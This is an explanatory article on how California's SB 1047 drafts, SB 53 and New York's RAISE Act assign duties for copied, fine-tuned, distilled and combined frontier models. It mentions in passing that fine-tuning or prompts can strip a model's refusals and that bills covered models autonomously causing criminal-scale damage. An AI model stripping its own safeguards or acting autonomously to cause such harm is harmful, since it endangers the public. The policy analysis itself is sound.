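# Derivative, fine-tuned and combined models under California and New York frontier AI laws

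## Copies, fine-tunes, distillations and combined systems

California and New York have both enacted frontier AI laws, which place duties on the developers of the most heavily trained general-purpose AI models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) both identify these models by the amount of computation used to train them, and require their developers to publish safety documents and report serious incidents. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier, stricter California bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

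Much of the AI in use is built from a model of this kind: a modified copy, a smaller model trained on its answers, or a product that combines it with other models and ordinary software. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that the public model hub Hugging Face listed more than a million models at the end of 2024, including over 80,000 altered versions of Llama, Meta's model family. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites the growth of Microsoft's service for running and modifying OpenAI's models, from about 1,000 client organisations to more than 18,000 during 2023, as a sign of how fast this part of the industry is expanding. Legislators who regulate the original developer must therefore also decide how to treat those who build on its model.

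### One model, five companies

Suppose Company A trains a model from scratch on a broad collection of text and code. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training runs data through it and adjusts the weights a little each time. The first stage, pre-training, uses the most computation and gives the model its general abilities. A later stage, fine-tuning, uses less computation and adjusts the weights further on specially prepared data. Company A fine-tunes the model to follow instructions and refuse certain requests, such as one for help with a chemical weapon. These refusals are among the model's safeguards.

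Engineers measure the size of A's training run in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on the kind of numbers computers use for fractions, and the laws count whole-number operations as well. Training compute is the total number of operations over the whole run, which people often confuse with the machine's speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which is rated at 312 trillion operations per second and so performs about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, 10,000 chips would take a year to reach 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in all the state laws. In practice they would take somewhat longer, because chips seldom reach their rated speed. Heim and Koessler price a run of that size at $70 million, excluding staff costs and assuming a rental rate they admit is optimistic. Pistillo and Villalobos use a figure of about $100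 million. Suppose A uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twice the threshold.

A now publishes the weights, making the model open-weight, so anyone can download a copy. Copying takes no training compute and doesn't change the weights, abilities or safeguards, but A loses control. While the model ran only on A's servers and customers reached it through a programming interface (an API), A could monitor their use and cut them off. It can't do either for copies on other people's machines.

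Company B downloads the model and fine-tunes it on medical records to make an assistant for hospitals. Williams and colleagues would call B a downstream developer, their term for anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies a foundation model that someone else developed. A foundation model is one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Fine-tuning changes the weights, making the model better at B's task but usually changing its general abilities little. It may also weaken the safeguards, sometimes without B intending it. Heim and Koessler estimate that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of the compute used for pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. At 1%, B uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which costs $1.4 million at their price. Pistillo and Villalobos cite cases below 0.01%, which would cost B less than $14,000. B controls the fine-tuned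 model. If B had fine-tuned it through A's API instead, A would still hold the weights and could inspect the data that B sent.

Company C wants a model small enough to run cheaply, so it collects a large number of answers from A's model and trains a smaller model on them. This is called distillation. The large model is the teacher and the small one is the student. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, fine-tuned six existing models from the Qwen and Llama families on 800,000 samples, most of them generated by its own large model. The six models have between 1.5 billion and 70 billion weights each. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports DeepSeek's claim that the students outperformed the small models it had tried to train directly by reinforcement learning, a method in which the model attempts tasks and a program scores the results. The comparison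 is DeepSeek's own, but it is consistent with data plotted by Pistillo and Villalobos, in which the best distilled models match undistilled ones with 60% less training compute.

C controls the student it trains, which may contain none of A's weights. DeepSeek's students, for example, started from the weights of Alibaba's and Meta's models and took only answers from the teacher. The student therefore picks up A's safeguards only to the extent that C's samples reflect them. C can train a student even if A has never published its weights. Orca, a model with 13 billion weights, learned from the outputs of GPT-4 and ChatGPT, both of which are closed.

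Distillation can take very little computing. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) that passes through the model. DeepSeek capped its samples at 32,768 tokens. If all 800,000 samples had been that long, running them through the largest student three times would have taken roughly 3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10^26. That figure excludes the computing used to train the teacher, produce the samples and train the student's own starting model. Whether the student reaches a statute's threshold may depend on whether the statute counts any of these.

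Company D leaves A's weights unchanged and writes a program around the model, called scaffolding, that lets it search the web, run code and carry on with a long task without a person approving each step. This uses no training compute unless D also fine-tunes the model to handle its tools better. The refusals stay in the weights, although users have got round refusals in several companies' models with prompts alone. The scaffolding changes what the model can do in the world, and D controls that because it runs the program. D may also use a lot of inference compute, the computing that runs a finished model, by letting the model work longer on each problem. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that, within limits, using 100 to 1,000 times as much inference compute can usually substitute for a hundredfold increase in training compute.

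Company E combines A's model with two models from other developers. One drafts answers, another scores the drafts, and the third sorts incoming requests. E trains nothing and leaves all three sets of weights unchanged. The product is a composite system whose performance depends as much on the arrangement as on any one part. E controls the arrangement and any weights it has downloaded. If it rents one of the models through an API, that model's developer can alter or withdraw it. Heim and Koessler observe that there is no commonly accepted line between a "model" and a "system". They count the weights and source code as the model, and everything else, including calls to other models, as part of the system.

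### Why legislators count operations

The 10^26 threshold is older than any of the state bills. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump has since revoked, required reports from companies training models above it. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25. Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for compute thresholds, and two of their arguments matter most to a legislator.

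One is that a regulator can use the total to attach duties to a model before its release. A's engineers can estimate the total from the model's design and the amount of data before training begins, and they know it when training ends. Nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists, or count its users until the public has it.

The other is that a large total is hard to avoid or hide. With a given design and training method, less compute produces a weaker model, so a developer who stays below the threshold gives up the abilities the threshold is meant to capture. A cloud company can also see how much computing a customer has bought without looking at the customer's data or design. Compute also rises with spending, so the threshold exempts small firms and university laboratories.

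The second argument is weaker than it looks, because governments could check developers' figures externally but have not yet built the means to do so. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and finds that all three rely on developers' own reports, with no independent technical way to confirm the figures. Heim and Koessler concede that no standard method of measurement exists. Their point about avoidance also holds only for a fixed training method, and C has changed the method. Pistillo and Villalobos focus on this gap, listing distillation, heavy fine-tuning, the enlargement of an existing model and extra inference as ways to keep or raise ability while the official total stays low. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey, reports a broader objection, that ability comes partly from how people use a model and that counting training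 operations cannot measure this.

Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk. Compute correlates with a model's error on its training task, error with ability, and ability with risk, but each correlation is weak. They want compute used only as a first filter, followed by closer tests of the models it identifies.

Heim and Koessler disagree with Pistillo and Villalobos about whether B's operations should go into the total. They would count only pre-training. They argue that fine-tuning adds little to the sum, that the research linking compute to performance rests on pre-training, and that recounting for every modified version would heavily burden the regulated companies and bring many more companies under regulation. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning once it passes 15% of the original compute. They derive that figure from published measurements of how a model's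 error falls as compute grows. The error varies by about 1% from chance alone, so an improvement has to reach 2% before one can be confident it is real, and by the formula 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 that takes 14.4% more compute. For A's model the threshold would be 3 × 10^25 FLOP, fifteen times what B used, so B's hospital assistant adds nothing to the count on either view.

### Scope, duty and harm

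A drafter who starts from a compute threshold still has three questions to settle, and public argument about these laws often runs them together.

The first question is which models are in scope, and A's model is. B's version is above the threshold before B does any work if A's operations count towards it, but at one-fiftieth of the threshold if only B's own operations count. C's student is far below the threshold on its own count, so a legislator who wants to cover it needs a rule that takes the teacher into account. For D and E, who have trained nothing new, it matters whether the law covers only models or also what people build around them.

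Putting B's version in scope does not settle whether A or B must publish the documents and report the incidents. According to Williams and colleagues, developers like A are few and well resourced, but they cannot foresee every change that others will make. Developers like B know what they changed but may know little about the underlying model, and there are thousands of them, from individuals to multinationals. Williams and colleagues expect that rules on A will be necessary to limit the risks of later modification, and they would add duties for B only where B can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

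The enacted laws address catastrophes on the scale of fifty people killed or seriously injured, or a billion dollars in damage. The last question is whether A, when it assesses the chance that its model will contribute to such an event, must account for B's weakened safeguards, or for an attack that someone carries out through E's product, in which A's model is one of three parts.

The answers can differ. A legislature could leave B's version out of scope and impose no duties on B, but still require A to plan for harm that B's version might cause. It could also bring C's student model into scope and impose the duties on C, while A, whose model served as the teacher, has no duties regarding what the student does.

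### The four texts on 4 December 2026

No federal statute had displaced the state laws by then. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) listed an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement as the main attempts to do so over the preceding year. The New York dates below come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley Rein. The signing date of SB 53 comes from the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

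- SB 1047, California. The legislature passed it in 2024 and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. It never became law.
- RAISE Act, 2025 text, New York. The legislature passed it in June 2025 and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, after negotiating changes for lawmakers to enact in the new year. The 2026 text has replaced it.
- SB 53, California. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. It has been in force since January 2026, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) notes.
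- RAISE Act, 2026 text, New York. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. It is enacted but not yet in effect, and its duties begin on 1 January 2027.

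## SB 1047's early drafts: the first developer answers for later versions

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in the California Legislature on 7 February 2024. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions up to 3 September, and the drafters changed the rule on modified models twice between April and July. Company A would have remained responsible for Company B's hospital assistant throughout, but the changes moved the point at which A stopped being responsible for a much heavier fine-tune.

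The bill put its duties on the developer of a "covered model". In the spring of 2024, it defined this as a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or one likely to perform as well as a model trained with that much compute would have in 2024. Wiener, who proposed the bill, said the largest existing models had used only about 10^25 FLOP, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for the 2 April hearing, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). As far as anyone knew, nobody had yet built a model that the bill would cover.

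### A's duties and B's in the April text

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), in its version of 8 April, defined a derivative model as any copy of another model, modified or not, or any combination of a model with other software. It excluded only "an entirely independently trained" model, and the amount of further training made no difference. Under this definition, B's assistant is a derivative of A's model, and so is D's product, which wraps A's model in a program. E's product is also a derivative if the other two models in it count as software. C's student is harder to classify because it may contain none of A's weights, but it learned from the answers of A's model and so is not obviously "entirely" independent.

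The main duties fell on A, as the developer of a covered model "that is not a derivative model". Before training, A had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out that its model would have a "hazardous capability". This meant the ability to help someone cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The term also covered $500 million of damage by a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human, and other threats of similar gravity. If A could rule these out, it certified this to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, and was exempt from most of the remaining duties.

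If A could not rule this out, A could still train the model but needed cybersecurity protections, a way to shut the model down and a written safety protocol with tests. A also could not release the model while there was an unreasonable risk that someone would use it, or a derivative of it, to cause one of these harms.

The definition of hazardous capability in effect required A to examine versions like B's and D's before B or D had made them. An ability counted even if it would appear only after fine-tuning and other changes "performed by third-party experts intending to demonstrate those abilities". The bill's list of such changes included further training, access to tools or data, the removal of safeguards, and combination with other software. A's testing therefore had to allow for experts who removed the model's refusals and connected it to tools, so showing that the model refused dangerous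 requests was not enough.

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the Attorney General could recover a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for a later one. At the price Heim and Koessler use, A's training run costs $140 million, so a first penalty could reach $14 million counting only the cost of computing. After actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could also seek damages for the people affected or the deletion of the weights.

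B had very few duties by comparison. The bill left A to place "reasonable requirements" on those who built derivatives, and its definition of a developer excluded "an application developer using sourced models". Wiener told the Senate committee that most AI startups, and everyone building applications, would have "zero new duties". The policy tracker MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* says more cautiously that the bill would absolve developers from many requirements for derivative models.

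A coalition of industry associations read the same text the opposite way, telling the committee that the definition of a covered model "scopes in any fine-tuning by downstream customers and users". Wiener's reading fit the bill as a whole better, but the coalition's had some basis. Two duties in the April text, to re-evaluate safeguards periodically and to report safety incidents, applied to the developer of a covered model with no exception for derivatives. By 5 June the drafters had limited both duties to the developer of a "nonderivative" model.

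Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, objected to the light treatment of B as well as the heavy treatment of A. It argued that a company would face fewer obligations if it built on an established developer's model than if it trained its own, so the bill would entrench the largest developers and leave fewer new models to compete with theirs. That follows from the structure of the April text, but only for a company large enough to train a covered model, since a company below the threshold had no obligations to avoid.

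### From no limit to 25 percent to 3 × 10^25 FLOP

Because the definition had no upper limit, a company could download A's published model, use more computing power on it than A had, and leave A answerable for the result. Zvi Mowshowitz, a supporter of the bill, considered this the biggest problem in the early text. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, his commentary on the June amendments, he wrote that it might have made anyone who released weights fully liable for unrelated models that others later trained on top of them.

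The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024), as amended on 5 June, addressed this by no longer treating a model as a derivative once someone had fine-tuned it with "greater than 25 percent" of the computing used to train the original. Mowshowitz, who had suggested a similar fix, defended the rule. He argued that the fine-tuner is responsible for the new version above 25 percent, but below it he told original developers, "you did most of the work, so you still bear the consequences." He wanted the drafters to specify that "fine-tuning" included further pre-training-style training, and he expected some awkward edge cases.

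A fine-tuner can apply a percentage threshold only if it knows how much compute was used to train the original model. The 5 June amendments therefore required A to give anyone who received a fine-tunable version enough information to work out whether they had exceeded the threshold. Mowshowitz read this as requiring A to disclose its FLOP count so that everyone else could divide it by four.

The percentage rule also left a gap. A fine-tune heavy enough to stop being a derivative did not automatically become a covered model. It still had to meet the general definition, which the same amendments had tightened to require both more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million of computing. The definition did not specify whose operations to count. Suppose a company fine-tuned A's model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, 30 percent of what A had used. If A's operations counted towards the total, the new version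 would stand at 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP and the fine-tuner would take on the full set of duties. If only the fine-tuner's own operations counted, the version would fall below the threshold and nobody would have duties as its developer. Mowshowitz assumed that responsibility would pass to the fine-tuner, which was surely the intention.

The rule lasted about two weeks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 18 June, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), set out amendments that replaced the percentage with a fixed number. If a company fine-tuned a covered model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP or more, the result became a new covered model and that company became its developer. At that point, according to the analysis, responsibility "switches over to the party that fine-tuned the model". This closed the gap, because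 the new version no longer had to reach 10^26 by itself.

A version below the limit was a "covered model derivative", a term the committee introduced. In its July description of the amended bill, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) lists three kinds: unmodified copies, copies with changes other than fine-tuning, and copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The committee's full text includes a fourth kind, a copy "combined with other software", which Foley & Lardner and the committee's own summary both omit. The definition therefore still covered products like D's and E's.

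To see what the two amendments did, suppose Company F, which is much richer than B, fine-tunes A's 2 × 10^26 FLOP model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The fine-tuning uses 20 percent as much computing as the original training and costs $28 million at Heim and Koessler's price.

| Text | Fine-tuning that makes a new model | Limit for A's model | Who answers for F's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | No amount is enough | None | A |
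| 5 June | More than 25% of the original computing | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | A |
| Committee amendments, June | 3 × 10^25 FLOP or more | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | F |

Under the April draft, F's version is a modified copy and A answers for it, as A would if F had used ten times as much compute. Under the 5 June draft, A still answers for it because 20 percent is below the limit. Under the committee's amendments, F exceeds the limit by 10^25 operations, so F must write a safety protocol, test its version and assess the risk before release. The law firm Orrick (2024) noted that, by July, a developer releasing a model of this kind would also have to certify its compliance to the Frontier Model Division under penalty of perjury. A keeps its duties for the original model, including testing for the risks of later modification, and the testing clause does not limit how large a modification A has to consider.

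The fixed limit and the percentage give the same answer for an original model of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Below that size, the fixed limit kept the first developer responsible for longer, until fine-tuning reached 30 percent of the original computing for a model right at the threshold. Above it, responsibility passed sooner, at 3 percent for a model of 10^27 FLOP. As frontier models grew, the same $21 million of fine-tuning would have been a smaller and smaller share of the work but would still have transferred all of the responsibility. That is hard to reconcile with Mowshowitz's reason for the percentage, that whoever did most of the work should answer for the result.

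The difference would have affected few companies. B's fine-tune is far below both limits. Even the heaviest fine-tune in Heim and Koessler's main comparison, at 14 percent of pre-training compute, would take 2.8 × 10^25 operations on A's model and leave A responsible under all three texts.

### The dispute over released weights

Opponents were most worried about developers who publish their weights. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), on behalf of a group of trade associations, told the Assembly committee that the bill would discourage developers from releasing models openly, because they would have to build in a shutdown capability and might be liable for uses they had no control over. CalChamber wanted liability to rest with the person who intended the harm, not with a developer "who could not foresee, let alone block, any and all conceivable uses". Chamber of Progress had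 also complained in the spring that developers would have to guard against harm by third parties as well as by the model itself.

The opponents' reading of the shutdown requirement in the April text was fair. The text defined a full shutdown as stopping the model, with all copies and derivatives, on every computer in the custody, control or possession of "a person". Some person has custody of every computer, so read literally, the clause covered every downloaded copy in the world, and no developer can shut down all copies of a model once it has published the weights. The Senate Judiciary Committee had similarly described the requirement as a "kill switch" for all copies "on all computers and storage devices".

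Mowshowitz had always taken the clause to cover only copies the developer held, and he welcomed the 5 June amendment as a clarification. The amendment replaced "a person" with the original developer or the operator of a large computing cluster. It also excluded models obtained under a licence granted to anyone without separate negotiation, which is roughly how open-weight releases work. CalChamber found the new wording hard to interpret and "altogether insufficient". The Assembly committee then narrowed the clause to derivatives "controlled by a developer". An unmodified copy now counted as a derivative, so a copy downloaded by a stranger was outside the requirement. The committee wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy" because the models they downloaded would contain no immutable kill switch.

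The drafters narrowed incident reporting in the same way, so that A had to report only incidents involving versions it controlled. Nobody can shut down a model once its weights are public. Mowshowitz saw this as exactly the danger, and he thought the two concessions gave open-weight developers an exemption that undermined the bill's purpose.

The amendments gave opponents much less on the duty before release. Under the committee's text, developer A still could not release its model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model "or covered model derivative can cause or enable a critical harm". A developer that publishes its weights has to make this judgment once, knowing that some people who download the model will remove its refusals.

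CalChamber argued that people who modify a model are responsible for what they do with it. Mowshowitz replied that publishing the model is the developer's act. He argued that safeguards on open weights are trivial to undo, so ending the original developer's responsibility at the first modification would be very close to having no rules for open models. He accepted that someone could believe open models should have no rules, and asked only that they say so openly.

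CalChamber overstated what the bill would do to A. The Attorney General would have had to show that A had violated its own duties, so A would not have been liable by default whenever a user caused harm. The bill also left everyone's obligations under other laws in place, so a person who used B's version in an attack would still have been answerable for it. The June texts required only "reasonable assurance", which the California Legislature defined on 5 June as something short of "full certainty or practical certainty". The familiar phrase "reasonable care" comes from the text that the Legislature passed in August.

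In the statements the two committees printed, Wiener and the bill's sponsors spent more effort on a different complaint, that the bill would burden small companies. Wiener pointed out that the bill's duties followed practices the leading developers had already adopted. Encode Justice, one of the three sponsoring groups, wrote that the bill would not burden startups or the businesses and academics who use AI tools. Both points are about B and do not help A decide whether it can safely publish its weights.

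The Assembly committee did address another of CalChamber's objections, that developers had to judge a model's dangers before training it, when there was nothing to test. CalChamber called this a catch-22. The Senate committee had replied that developers who could not rule out the dangers in advance could still train the model if they took precautions. The Assembly committee went further and removed the exemption for models that developers judged safe. Every developer of a covered model would have to write a protocol first, then assess the finished model before release.

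Two of the committee's other changes increased A's responsibility. The earlier text had exempted derivatives from most duties without requiring that someone else own them. The committee noticed that A could copy its own model onto different hardware and claim the exemption for the copy, so it added the term "covered model derivative", which made A responsible for its copies as well as the original. The committee also removed a limit on which harms counted. Previously, a harm counted only if it would have been significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model. The committee worried that this would exclude a stabbing spree by a robot, because the robot's creator could have used a knife instead. The replacement excluded only harms from information that was already publicly accessible.

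The committee shared some of the opponents' doubts about how much the original developer could foresee. At the 10^26 threshold, it wrote, the developer had to guarantee that the model would stay safe through fine-tuning that used nearly a third as much computing as the original training, and "It is not clear that this is possible." For comparison, the committee noted that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, according to leaked specifications that it thought roughly right. OpenAI's guidance suggested that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens.

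The second figure is one 65-millionth of the first. Training takes about the same computing per token at either stage, so the same fraction of the computing used to train A's model would be about 3 × 10^18 FLOP, a ten-millionth of the fixed limit. A change in behaviour is not necessarily dangerous, and the committee did not claim it was. But the comparison implies that a company could change A's model in ways A had never tested without coming close to the point where it took over any responsibility.

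The committee addressed the problem by letting the Frontier Model Division revise both computing thresholds from 2027, as evidence accumulated on how much fine-tuning makes a safe model unsafe. CalChamber acknowledged that the amendments had taken "important steps" towards addressing the open-source community's concerns, but still opposed the bill.

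## SB 1047 as passed and vetoed

Senator Wiener made one more large set of amendments on 15 August 2024, before the Legislature passed the bill. The Assembly voted 49 to 15 for it on 28 August, the Office of Senator Scott Wiener announced, and the Senate voted 29 to 9 for it the next day, according to the office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* credits many of the August changes to Anthropic, an AI developer that had offered to support the bill if lawmakers amended it.

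The amendments were partly meant to guarantee that a company with a small fine-tuning project would never come under the law. The drafters put this guarantee into two definitions, and in one of them it seems to have had an unintended effect.

### New models and derivatives

Under the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a company could create a covered model in two ways. It could train one with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million, or fine-tune an existing covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP at a cost of more than $10 million. The company was to estimate the cost itself, using the average market price of cloud computing at the start of the work. Anyone who did either was the model's developer.

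A covered model derivative was a copy of a covered model, of one of four kinds:

- an unmodified copy
- a copy with post-training modifications "unrelated to fine-tuning", such as access to new tools
- a copy that someone had fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million
- a copy combined with other software

For simplicity, this example uses a price of one dollar per 10^18 operations, so 10^26 FLOP cost $100 million and A's model costs $200 million. Heim and Koessler's price, which gave the earlier figure of $140 million, is 30 percent lower. A's model is a covered model at either price. At the lower price, however, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs only $70 million, so a developer could use up to about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP before its model met the dollar test.

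Here is how the definitions sort four fine-tunes of A's model, at a dollar per 10^18 operations:

| Fine-tuning compute | Cost | Status on the literal wording | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^25 FLOP (Company F) | $40 million | New covered model | F |
| 2 × 10^25 FLOP | $20 million | Covered model derivative | A |
| 5 × 10^24 FLOP | $5 million | Outside the fine-tuning clause | Unclear |
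| 2 × 10^24 FLOP (Company B) | $2 million | Outside the fine-tuning clause | Unclear |

F becomes a developer, as it would have under the June amendments, and A remains responsible when the company spends $20 million. A is not responsible for the $5 million fine-tune. That fine-tune is much too small to create a new covered model, and it is not a derivative either, because a fine-tuned copy was a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. B's hospital assistant is in the same position.

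Read literally, the fine-tuning clause covered only fine-tunes that used between 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP, or 5 to 15 percent of the compute used to train A's model. Heim and Koessler estimate that a typical fine-tune uses around 1 percent of the original training compute. The clause would therefore not have covered most of the fine-tunes that companies make.

### The $10 million floor

This is an interpretation of the wording, and no court ruled on it because the governor vetoed the bill. The clause's history suggests a drafting error.

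In the text that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out in June, neither fine-tuning definition had a dollar amount, so every fine-tune of a covered model was either a new covered model or a derivative. This matches the July summaries, in which Foley & Lardner described fine-tuned derivatives, and Orrick described fine-tuned covered models, only by the number of computing operations. The $10 million figure was added in August. It appears in both definitions in the enrolled bill and in the copy in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI laws.

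Nathan Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, he explained that a person who fine-tuned a covered model using less than $10 million of computing would not be a developer and would have no obligations, and that no government agency could change this new threshold.

The words have that effect in the definition of a covered model. In the definition of a derivative, they don't help the fine-tuner, who already had no obligations below the threshold for a new covered model. They could help only company A, which would no longer be responsible for the modified versions of its model that cost the least to make. Calvin did not list such a concession among the amendments.

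The bill would also have raised the $10 million figure in the definition of a covered model with inflation from 2026, but not the $10 million figure in the definition of a derivative. The drafters appear to have copied the phrase from the first definition into the second without thinking through its effect there.

As computing became cheaper, the clause would also have stopped covering any fine-tunes. At a third of a dollar per 10^18 operations, 3 × 10^25 FLOP would cost $10 million, so no fine-tune could be both small enough and expensive enough to count as a derivative. Below that price, a fine-tune slightly above 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have cost too little to make a new covered model and been too large to count as a derivative. Mowshowitz presumed that prices would fall this far by January 2027. Legislators are unlikely to have wanted a category that might be empty within two and a half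 years.

The literal reading would also have given A an easy way to avoid its duties. Developers usually fine-tune their own models before release, at a small fraction of the cost of pre-training. If A spent $2 million on this, it could argue that the version it sold was neither the covered model nor a derivative. In June the committee had closed a very similar loophole, which would have let A avoid its duties by copying its own model onto different hardware. The natural reply is that A's fine-tuning is part of training the model, and Mowshowitz counted a developer's own fine-tuning towards the $100 million.

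### Could another clause catch a cheap fine-tune?

In many cases, B's copy would count as a covered model derivative. If B connects its assistant to a hospital's records, it has made a modification "unrelated to fine-tuning", because the bill lists access to tools or data as a post-training modification. If B builds the assistant into an application, it has combined the copy with other software. Neither clause sets a minimum cost. The clearest exception is a copy that a company fine-tunes and posts online without modifying it in any other way.

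Courts generally avoid reading a statute in a way that makes part of it pointless. This counts against the further argument that the posted file becomes a derivative as soon as anyone runs it, since every model needs some software to run. Under that reading, nearly every fine-tune in use would be a derivative, whatever it cost, and the fine-tuning clause would have almost no purpose.

Another argument is that B's version is itself a covered model, because its weights come mostly from a training run of more than 10^26 FLOP. But that reasoning would also make every copy of A's model a covered model, and the bill would then have had no need for a separate category for derivatives.

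A court that wanted to repair the clause could have read its grammar differently. The clause refers to a quantity of computing "not exceeding" 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. "The cost of which" might mean the cost of the full 3 × 10^25 operations, rather than the cost of the computing that the fine-tuner used. B's assistant would then be a derivative, because B stayed below a limit that would have cost $30 million to reach. This reading is a little strained, because the clause has the developer assess the cost at the market price "at the start of fine-tuning", which fits an actual project better than a hypothetical one. But the bill also directed courts to construe it liberally "to effectuate its purposes", which plainly included making A think about modified versions of its model.

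Most contemporary accounts of the bill simplified the clause. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative as a copy or modified version of a covered model, without mentioning a minimum cost. The law firm Pillsbury likewise included fine-tuned versions without mentioning one. Mowshowitz wrote that the original developer was responsible for fine-tunes below $10 million, which is the opposite of what the fine-tuning clause provides on its face.

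Two other accounts mentioned the $10 million threshold without explaining its function. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported that the bill covered derivative projects in which a third party had invested $10 million or more. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, repeated the cost condition for derivatives but changed "not exceeding" 3 × 10^25 FLOP to "at least". That wording would make a fine-tuned derivative the same as a new covered model.

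None of these descriptions mentions that the wording left out the cheapest fine-tunes, though someone may have pointed it out elsewhere. The drafters almost certainly intended Mowshowitz's version.

### Splitting a fine-tune between companies

Calvin described a second August change to the fine-tuning rules, which made a fine-tuner a developer only if its own fine-tuning reached the threshold. The drafters made this change because a person who downloaded an open-weight model might not know how much fine-tuning others had already done to it.

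Suppose one company fine-tunes A's model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes the result, and a second company downloads that version and fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Together they have used as much compute as F did alone, but neither is a developer.

It is unclear who is responsible for the final version, because the bill does not say whether to count each company's work separately or together. If a court counted the work separately, the final version would still be a derivative and A would remain responsible for it. If the court added the work together, the total would exceed the limit for a derivative, and the final version would be a new covered model that no single company had developed.

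Companies might also divide the work on purpose to evade the threshold. Calvin answered that "common law legal standards", meaning rules judges have built up through their decisions, would prevent people from coordinating their runs in this way. He did not name a doctrine or a case, so the claim is hard to assess on its own.

The bill supports him better than the common law does. Its definition of a "person" included any "group of persons acting in concert", so two companies that agreed to do half the work each were arguably one person who had done all of it, and therefore a developer. The bill also directed courts to disregard the corporate structure of affiliated companies if they had purposely and unreasonably arranged it to limit their liability and it would frustrate the recovery of penalties or damages. A company that split a $40 million project among four subsidiaries would have taken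 a considerable risk.

Neither provision covers strangers who build on each other's published models without any agreement. The amendment was supposed to protect these people, and Calvin made no claim about them.

The fixed dollar amount also limited what the state could do later. The final bill let the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency, revise the compute limit for fine-tuning. But at a price of one dollar per 10^18 FLOP, lowering the limit below 10^25 FLOP would have had no further effect, because fine-tuning with less compute than that would still have cost less than $10 million. At lower prices, the agency would have had even less room to lower the limit.

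### What A owed for versions made by others

The August amendments changed the standard A had to meet from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", which Calvin called the most common standard in existing liability law. Reasonable care is the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. In judging A's care, a court would consider the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully A followed it, how it compared with similar developers' protocols, and how rigorously A had investigated the risks.

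Before training its model, A had to write a protocol that included a procedure for testing whether the model or derivatives of it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The protocol had to describe how the tests would assess the risks of post-training modifications. It also had to address the possibility that someone would use the model to modify a model, or to create another covered model, in a dangerous way.

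This largely closes the gap left by the $10 million floor. The bill defined a post-training modification as a change to a model's capabilities "by any means", including fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards, and set no minimum cost. A therefore had to consider in its tests what someone could do to its model for $5 million, or for $5,000, even if the result would not have been a derivative.

Before release, A had to assess its model and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It also had to take reasonable care to install safeguards that would prevent the model and its derivatives from causing or materially enabling a critical harm. If an unreasonable risk of such a harm remained, A could not release the model. In June, this ban applied to a risk that the model or a derivative "can cause or enable" a critical harm. The final text narrowed it to a risk that one of them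 "will cause or materially enable" such a harm.

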